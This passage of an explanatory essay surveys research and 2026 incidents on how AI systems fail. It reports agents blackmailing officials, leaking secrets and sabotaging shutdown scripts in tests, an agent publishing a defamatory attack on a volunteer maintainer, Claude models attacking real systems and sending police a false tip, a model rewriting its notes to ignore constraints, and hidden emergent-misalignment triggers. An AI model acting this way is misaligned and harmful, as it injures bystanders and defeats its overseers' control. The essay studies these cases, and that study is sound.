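The more important part of Amodei's objection is that a model may not choose its actions by their consequences at all. Mowshowitz answers that such a model could still seek power, because an agent guided by virtue ethics would also conclude that it was good to become more powerful, and so would most agents that follow moral rules. He accepts that current models are psychologically complex, but regards the complexity as a way of coping with their limitations. He expects it to disappear as the limitations do, leaving a system that effectively acts optimally. Studying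 today's models cannot settle this prediction about future AI, but it can show whether AI systems become more consistent as they improve.

### Measuring the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic. They reasoned that an AI's errors should be consistent across repeated attempts if it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, and should vary if it is a "hot mess."

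Statisticians have long separated these two kinds of error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias. A scale whose readings jump around the true weight has variance. The average error splits neatly into the two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training many versions of a model. Hägele and colleagues instead took one finished model and had it do the same task about 30 times. They then calculated its error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means every error is consistent, and 1 means none are.

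Suppose three models answer a multiple-choice question ten times each, and the right answer is A. The Brier score, one of the formulas in the paper, treats the answers as points: A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Bias² is the squared distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and that average.

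| Model | A (right) | B | C | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Scattered | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Mostly right | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

For example, the stubborn model's average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0), so its Bias² is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The stubborn and scattered models are wrong equally often, but the scattered one has twice the error-incoherence. The best of the three models has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes follow no pattern.

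The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science (a test called GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals
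- a toy problem, in which the researchers trained small networks to copy an optimizer as it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, on every kind of task. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

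As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers called the latter trend noisy. In the toy problem, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so they apparently learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody had trained for. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They made an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Such errors are consistent and could come to dominate as other errors shrink.

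### Do benchmark errors reveal anything about goals?

The paper got a hostile reception on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM complained that it switched between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" by the technical definition, yet it would hardly ever fail. He asked why such incoherence should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue goals contrary to their interests.

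RobertM also pointed out that lacking an ability is different from pursuing the wrong goal. The small networks in the toy problem had a large bias because they could not follow the path, not because they were trying to go somewhere else. The benchmarks have the same problem. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception about chemistry, but the paper's measure counts this as bias, which is supposed to represent systematic misalignment. This seems to be the most serious objection to using the results as evidence about goals.

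One of the researchers agreed that the term had confused people, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, apologized for a hasty blog post about the work and revised it, but he defended the paper itself. He wrote that everyone expects models to get better at hitting their targets, and that the paper is about what their misses will look like. He thought having the model with the tiny bias would be a "much better position to be in", because its misbehavior would be less likely to add up across copies or over time. A model that schemed against its developers would count as biased, because it would consistently reach an outcome they did not want.

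That is true only if the scheming happens while someone is measuring it. RobertM replied that a deceptive model could look friendly, if a little erratic, throughout the tests. Instrumental convergence also weakens Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance. If each copy of a model pursued a different mistaken goal, their final aims would be inconsistent, but every copy might still have a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

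David Johnston, another participant in the discussion, offered a more limited defense of the paper. In one version of the standard worry, a model's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal will. Its failures should then be consistent, because it would pursue the wrong goal competently. Random failures are therefore some evidence against that worry. Johnston thought it would be fair to call the paper "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming, which seems about right.

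Two other posts questioned the result about length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggested that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern may come mostly from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argued that "incoherence" covers three different problems. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to check for a danger it could easily have discovered, or weigh its values badly. The post predicted that lost instructions cause most of the errors in long tasks, and proposed repeating the instructions just before the decision to see whether the errors go away.

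The most damaging criticism of the claim about size came in October 2026, when Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) examined the paper's main formula in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. The formula differs from the Brier score but has the same quirk in a stronger form. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. A family of models can therefore seem to become less coherent because it is becoming more accurate.

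Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On all four, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest questions. The result about length is harder to explain by the quirk. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, so the quirk should lower their scores on those questions.

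Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, on 175 questions to which contradictory answers would be hard to excuse. One question was whether it is all right to drive home after four beers, and another was what the model would do if it could copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. The researchers warn that a good score does not prove a model coherent. Consistent answers also do not make a system an optimizer, since a person trained to give standard answers would be consistent too. But the result does count against the idea that leading models are too erratic to hold any position for long.

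### A villain learned from bad code

Other research found something much closer to Amodei's violent personalities. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model in one narrow kind of bad behavior could make it hostile in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the replies did not warn them about it.

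The researchers then asked the model about topics unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what to do when bored. Some of its answers praised Nazis, stated falsehoods or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the new training examples. For comparison, the researchers trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither kind of training produced the effect. The flawed code therefore seems to have mattered because of what it implied about whoever wrote it.

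Someone who quietly gives a trusting beginner code that a hacker could exploit is probably careless or malicious. Training a model to write such replies may make it more likely to take on that person's whole character, including their opinions about Nazis. Amodei explains the cheating experiment in much the same way.

Researchers have found some support for this inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognizable ideas. One feature seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. A small amount of further training on harmless data reversed the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to it.

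In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features. In four openly available models, they found that bad training strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model could make up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

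This behavior looks like malice, unlike the paperclip maximizer's. A bored user who asks for suggestions poses no threat to the model and has nothing useful to it, so a dangerous reply serves no obvious goal, though it does fit a character who enjoys causing harm. But most of this evidence concerns what models write rather than what they do.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that the character can be hidden. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen by accident in a company's training data, and asked the usual questions. Then they repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure examples.

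| Model | Insecure share of training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Ordinary tests would have made these models look nearly harmless. Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

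A cue could still trigger misalignment after 10,000 examples of good behavior. The misalignment also persisted under a version of the remedy that Anthropic had used against cheating, in which the training prompt presents the bad behavior as acceptable. Prompts that resembled that one could then trigger the misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it.

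Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) concluded in *An Emergent Mirage* that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers had claimed. They trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and sensible financial advice and reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 sensible examples seemed to cure the model and protect it against a relapse. But the sensible answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the cured model could relapse.

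The villainous persona is also inconsistent. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 20 times to describe itself, it took the same position every time, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts. When asked about goals its developers had not intended, the insecure-code model wrote in one answer that it wanted power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place, no matter what it took. Across all the questions, it averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions. Another model, trained on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. The insecure-code model also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of its inconsistency may simply be damage from the training.

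### Three ways to fail

A model might competently pursue a wrong goal, act out a harmful persona, or make erratic mistakes. Most of the evidence for wrong goals comes from tests that put agents under pressure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments by Lynch and colleagues, who gave agents harmless business goals and then created a conflict, such as a change in the company's direction. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors. They seemed to use harm as a means to an end, as one would expect if the catastrophe argument were right.

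But Amodei uses the same kind of blackmail to illustrate how strange models' psychology is, and Evan Hubinger has compared it to the behavior of fictional AI characters. An observer who sees only the blackmail can't easily tell whether the model is planning toward a goal or playing a character.

Graham and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. When other researchers made it clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, most of the resistance disappeared. An agent that gave no weight to its instructions would have resisted in both cases. The models seem to have been resolving an unclear request.

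| Failure | What repeated trials would show | Best evidence so far | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent pursuit of a wrong goal | Different methods, same unwanted result | Blackmail and leaks by agents with business goals | Artificial scenarios that a model may treat as stories |
| Harmful persona | A similar hostile manner in unrelated situations | Emergent misalignment; features for villainous characters | The personas are unstable and sensitive to details of the data |
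| Incoherent error | A different mistake each time | Hägele and colleagues on long tasks | Errors on questions with a right answer may reveal little about goals |

One of these failures can also lead to another. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, the training environments rewarded behavior the company did not want, which is a standard way of giving a system a wrong goal. The resulting model behaved badly in general, as if it had taken on a persona.

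The change could also happen in the opposite direction in a more capable model. An agent that acted out an evil mastermind well would have to make plans, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The effect on other people would be much the same whether the agent wanted power or was playing a character who did.

Models trained into a villainous persona give inconsistent answers, which is the main obstacle to their behaving like single-minded optimizers, but this may be temporary. Graham and colleagues restored consistency in models trained on politically slanted economics answers by adding an equal amount of innocuous data. They did not try this with the insecure-code model. Dubiński and colleagues did mix harmless conversations into the insecure code, and their models still gave hostile answers when a prompt contained a particular cue. If mixing also made such a persona consistent,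 the model would be stable, pleasant in ordinary use and reliably hostile under particular conditions. Neither group tested for that combination.

A system's erratic errors are less likely to develop into a goal than to fade and expose one it already had. Companies want agents that can finish long jobs, so they have good reason to train away random mistakes. Amodei writes that models become more coherent over long tasks as they become more capable, so he and Mowshowitz agree about the direction of change but disagree about what the more coherent systems will be like. Removing random mistakes will make a system safer if training has given it the right aims, but if those aims are slightly wrong, the mistakes may be the only thing preventing it from pursuing them effectively.

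## When AI agents do harm, does anger play any part?

Most of the blackmail and sabotage that researchers have seen from AI agents took place in fictional companies with fictional staff. In 2026, agents also affected real people who had not agreed to take part in any test. One agent wrote about a volunteer programmer as if it were furious with him. Anthropic's models got into other people's computer systems and sent the police a false tip about a murder, apparently without expressing anger.

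### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent searched the internet for information about him, wrote an attack of about 1,100 words, published it on its blog and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh's description of the post, which used "the language of oppression and justice", accused him of prejudice and argued that he was "better than this". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

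The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and his own analysis in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator called this a "social experiment". The agent ran on models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments, and blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

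After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and told the agent to "act more professional" after learning that it had been badly received. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

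A plain-English file called SOUL.md gave the agent its personality. It began by calling the agent important and "a scientific programming God!" It recommended strong opinions and well-placed swearing, and it told the agent "Don't stand down" if humans or other AIs tried to bully or intimidate it. But it also recommended "charm over cruelty" and had a rule against being an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a chatbot to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get around its training, and he found none in the file.

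The file also contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared or changed, so the agent may have written it.

Shambaugh put the odds that the agent had acted on its own at 75 percent. The agent had submitted the code, published the attack and apologized within one 59-hour stretch of activity, and he thought the research and long posts had been produced too quickly for a person. The posts contained obvious fabrications and many habits of AI prose, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

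Shambaugh gave 20 percent to the possibility that the operator had ordered or approved the attack. The operator could have sent the agent instructions at any point, might have invented the personality file, and stayed anonymous. He gave the remaining 5 percent to the possibility that a human had been posing as an AI all along. In support of this, he cited a Tsinghua University study which estimated that 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people pretending to be bots.

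These odds are the injured party's own estimate, but he lists evidence both for and against the explanation he favors. They leave a one-in-four chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the attack, in which case human anger may well have played a part. One reader of his blog suggested that the operator had identified with the character, taken the rejection personally and used the character to hit back. The operator's statement does not help much. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say", although the denials before and after it suggest a missing "not".

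### Resentment or pressure

If the agent did act alone, it may have been playing a resentful character. A model with the persona of a brilliant programmer who never backs down might write what such a person would write after a snub. Examples of rejected contributors denouncing gatekeepers are plentiful online. Another reader of the blog thought people were anthropomorphizing the agent too much, since it had no feelings to hurt and was responding the way it had seen others respond.

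The attack also makes sense as a way to pressure Shambaugh. The agent's job was to get its code accepted, and he was blocking it. He described the attack as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent posted the link where the people who could reverse the decision would see it, and it told Shambaugh he was "better than this," which left him a way to prove it by changing his mind. The plan might have worked, since roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

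Some of the evidence is little help in deciding whether anger played a part. The operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so it would probably have blogged about a rejection anyway, and only the post's hostility needs explaining. "Don't stand down" could describe a proud character or be an instruction to keep trying. The apology is also ambiguous. It came after the operator had asked for more professional behavior, and an agent that only wanted its code accepted might also apologize once an attack had backfired.

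Researchers could learn more by rerunning a similar agent many times and changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the situation | If the agent is acting out resentment | If the agent is applying pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reverse the rejection | It still attacks | It moves on to another project |
| A second maintainer offers to take the code from a polite contributor | It often attacks anyway | It stays polite |
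| The personality file no longer calls it a god | Attacks become rarer | Little changes |
| The rejection is insulting instead of courteous | The attack gets nastier | Little changes |

Measurements inside the model might also help. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* recounts that Anthropic found a "desperation" signal inside Claude that rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. Suppose a signal for resentment rose when the agent's code was rejected, and suppressing it prevented the attack but left the agent trying just as hard to get its code accepted. That would favor the resentful persona as the explanation.

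None of this is likely to settle what happened in February. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent beyond its public activity on GitHub, and because the operator kept switching models, it is unclear which one wrote the attack. The tests would show what agents like this one tend to do. They might also show a mixture of anger and calculation, since a person with a grudge can be calculating too.

A few days later, another AI system harmed Shambaugh without any grievance against him. Ars Technica covered the dispute, then retracted its article because an AI tool had made up quotations and attributed them to him. His blog blocks AI tools from collecting its text, and he guessed that the tool had invented the quotations because it couldn't read the blog.

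### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a series of less dramatic failures by its Claude models. During tests and internal work, the models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

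It described most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, a model helping with a researcher's statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying for access.

The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the tip, in which the model said it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street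 named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page contained no description of a suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

Claude submitted the tip late on 18 July. It was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police in October, a delay they called "unacceptable". In a statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators trying to find answers.

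The four categories and the passages that Bot Mutiny and Fortune quote contain no angry, resentful or frightened text from a model. The tip was polite. Anthropic thought the model had only been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone, though it said further analysis might change its view. The model asked for a reply to an address it hadn't given, which supports Anthropic's view because a model competent at deception would have noticed the missing address.

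The tip doesn't fit "persistence" very well, since nothing was stopping the model from doing what Anthropic had asked. It filled in a form because the task called for that sort of thing. It is unclear whether the model registered that police officers might read the result, though they would have received the same tip either way. If it did register this and sent the tip anyway, it behaved like an indifferent optimizer on a very small scale. If it never distinguished a real form from an exercise, it misunderstood its situation, and better information might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

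Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them, according to New York Times reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. It is unknown how often such incidents happen. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. By the time Anthropic published its report, it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

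### Recklessness without rage

Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe than four break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. In those break-ins, Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and they attacked real organizations' systems.

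In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to finish the exercise. The company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had also linked harmful conduct to flawed training tasks that a model can pass by cheating.

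For the assessment, researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them, which nobody has been able to do for MJ Rathbun. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

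Some models were less persistent. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the exercise's scope. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, though it kept going in most reruns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise after finding its target unreachable. According to SecurityWeek, 87 percent of that model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1 percent raised the possibility they belonged to someone else.

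An agent that gave weight only to its goal would ignore authorization unless breaking the rules hindered that goal, and it would be unlikely to ask to give up. These models seem to have given other considerations some weight, but often too little, and they tended to believe whatever let them continue. Similarly, a builder who badly wants to finish by Friday may persuade himself that a wall isn't load-bearing, even if he isn't angry with anyone who lives upstairs.

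The investigation also gives a reason not to take calm text at face value. In July, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning to say that they attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it regretted making such strong claims on that basis. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and tests of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure than it sounded. The same caution applies to emotion, since neither MJ Rathbun's furious post nor the polite note to the Philadelphia police establishes what was going on inside the model that wrote it.

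### Rogues, escapes and false tips

Journalists easily found emotional language for MJ Rathbun because the agent had supplied it. PC Gamer's headline used the verb "retaliate" and described the agent's blog post as "angry", though it put only the second word in quotation marks. The Decoder referred to the agent's "aggression" in a subheading and traced it to the personality file. Both articles made clear that software had written the attack, and PC Gamer spent more space on what cheap, automated smears could do to people than on the agent's mood.

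Anthropic's models had not written anything comparable, but some headlines still cast them as rebels. Chan (2026) covered the July break-ins for the Associated Press and Fortune in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Someone had left the internet connection open, so the models had, as Anthropic wrote in August, "no need to 'hack out' of anything". Virtualization Review (2026) used the phrase "goes rogue" in its headline. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) was more restrained. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* rejected the escape story, stating that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

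OpenAI's disclosures in September got similar treatment. The company described six incidents of concerning behavior, and The Daily Beast ran a short item about them titled *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident*, under the label "A-I'M SCARED". The item described an unreleased model that had edited 27 of its own notes to tell itself to ignore its constraints. One note described a persona "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", which never had to apologize or refuse unless it chose to.

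This case is harder to call calm persistence because the model, like Sydney, had written about freedom. But the note isn't angry. It describes the user as an equal who should also benefit from their exchange of information. It also resembles the prompts that people write to get chatbots to drop their rules. Shambaugh's post reproduces one that requires the chatbot to print "I'm free!" before answering. The model may have used the talk of liberation as a tool, reusing a familiar formula for getting past restrictions. It may equally have taken on the character that the formula describes. The Daily Beast's item, a single paragraph based on the New York Times's reporting, mentioned neither possibility.

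Headlines about the police tip were plainer, such as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Even Bot Mutiny, despite its name, was matter-of-fact. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) was the most emotional headline of the group, but it described the police as furious rather than the AI model.

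| Incident | Coverage | Words in the headline | Motive they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun, February | PC Gamer | "retaliate", "angry" | Revenge |
| Claude break-ins, July | Chan, in Fortune | "broke out of its cage" | Escape |
| Claude break-ins, July | Virtualization Review | "goes rogue" | Rebellion |
| Claude break-ins, July | Axios | "compromised real-world systems" | None |
| OpenAI disclosures, September | The Daily Beast | "goes rogue", "terrifying" | Rebellion |
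| Police tip, October | CBS News | "false homicide tip" | None |
| Police tip, October | Landymore | "bogus tip", "posing as a person" | Deceit |
| Claude's unintended actions, October | Rijo | "workarounds" | Getting past an obstacle |

This small selection of English-language headlines can show that reporters and editors sometimes described unemotional conduct as rebellion, but not how often. "Rogue" is also ambiguous. Some readers will picture a machine turning on its makers, while others will understand only that it did something it shouldn't have. Reporters and editors may not have used such words for the police tip because the story already had a grieving family and an angry police department, so they didn't need to give the machine a motive.

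Editors had some choice in how to present these incidents. PBS ran Chan's Associated Press report on the July break-ins with a headline stating only that Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations during testing. The article referred to OpenAI's "rogue models" when describing an earlier incident. An expert quoted in it made something close to the standard argument about indifferent optimizers, saying that people who give an AI a goal and let it decide how to reach it should not be surprised when it "technically" satisfies the objective in ways they never intended.

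## What does the public think makes AI dangerous?

Reporters sometimes described calm AI agents as rebels, but their readers may have pictured something else. A survey can measure how worried people are about AI, which harms they have in mind, or how they think those harms would come about. The complaint that Sydney gave the public a wrong idea of the risk concerns the last of these. Pollsters have asked a great deal about how worried people are, but very little about how they think AI would cause harm.

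### How worried people are

In April 2023, two months after Sydney's outbursts, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Almost half were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reported responses to the same question from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more sets of responses.

Other pollsters have worded the question differently. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses a Yahoo News poll of 1,770 adults. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The newest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

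| Date | Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | YouGov, via MarketingProfs | Same | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Same | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News, via SmarterArticles | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, via Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
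| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The last three rows don't form a trend. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, and someone could say yes while thinking it very unlikely. The Argument's poll counted only voters who called extinction likely. Quinnipiac also asked its question soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

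Rethink Priorities, a research organization, pointed out in 2023 that "concerned" could mean people thought extinction was probable, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it. In its poll of 2,444 adults that April, 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. Three years later, almost all of the voters who told The Argument that AI would probably wipe out humanity did not name AI as one of the two most important issues.

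In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours suggested that a YouGov figure of 46 percent might mean people could worry less about sounding like science fiction when discussing the risk. But the figure could have been just as high if respondents had got their idea of the risk from science fiction.

### Which harms people name

For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Fifty-seven percent rated the risks of AI to society as high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. In this group, 27 percent said AI would erode human abilities and relationships, which was the most common reason. Another 18 percent mentioned inaccurate information, 17 percent people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent crime and other malicious uses.

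Answers about control sound closest to the catastrophe argument, but the example Pew chose is mostly about slow government. A man in his sixties wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI" and that the technology would outpace our ability to anticipate its results. He might have had a catastrophe in mind, but he did not mention AI with goals of its own. Even if everyone who gave this kind of answer meant runaway AI, they would make up only about one in ten American adults.

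Many more people accept the idea of an AI acting on its own when a pollster suggests it. In the Yahoo News poll, 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous agents.

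Many people also worry about jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, covered a poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them his main worry was losing his job, and he could already picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

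Little in these answers suggests that the public is preoccupied with angry machines. But someone who worries about losing control of AI could be imagining either Sydney with access to weapons or Bostrom's paperclip factories, and most pollsters would record the same answer for both.

### The objection that AI has no feelings

Some evidence about how people imagine harm from AI comes from those who don't expect any. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI scientists signed it. In a Rethink Priorities poll weighted to represent the US population, 59 percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.

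Rethink Priorities then recruited another 1,101 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyzes the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments into themes, and another reviewed the sorting. A comment could belong to several themes.

The most common objection, mentioned by 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more. Others simply denied that AI would cause extinction (23.4 percent) or thought it was not a threat yet (21.6 percent), and 8.8 percent wrote that people would stay in control of AI. Only 5 percent, or about 17 people, argued that AI was not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm.

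One of those 17 thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion". This is a mistake, because an optimizer that is indifferent to people needs only a goal to have such a reason. We would expect the public to make this mistake if they had learned about AI risk from Sydney. Four of the five comments that Rethink Priorities printed to illustrate the theme mention sentience, consciousness or emotion.

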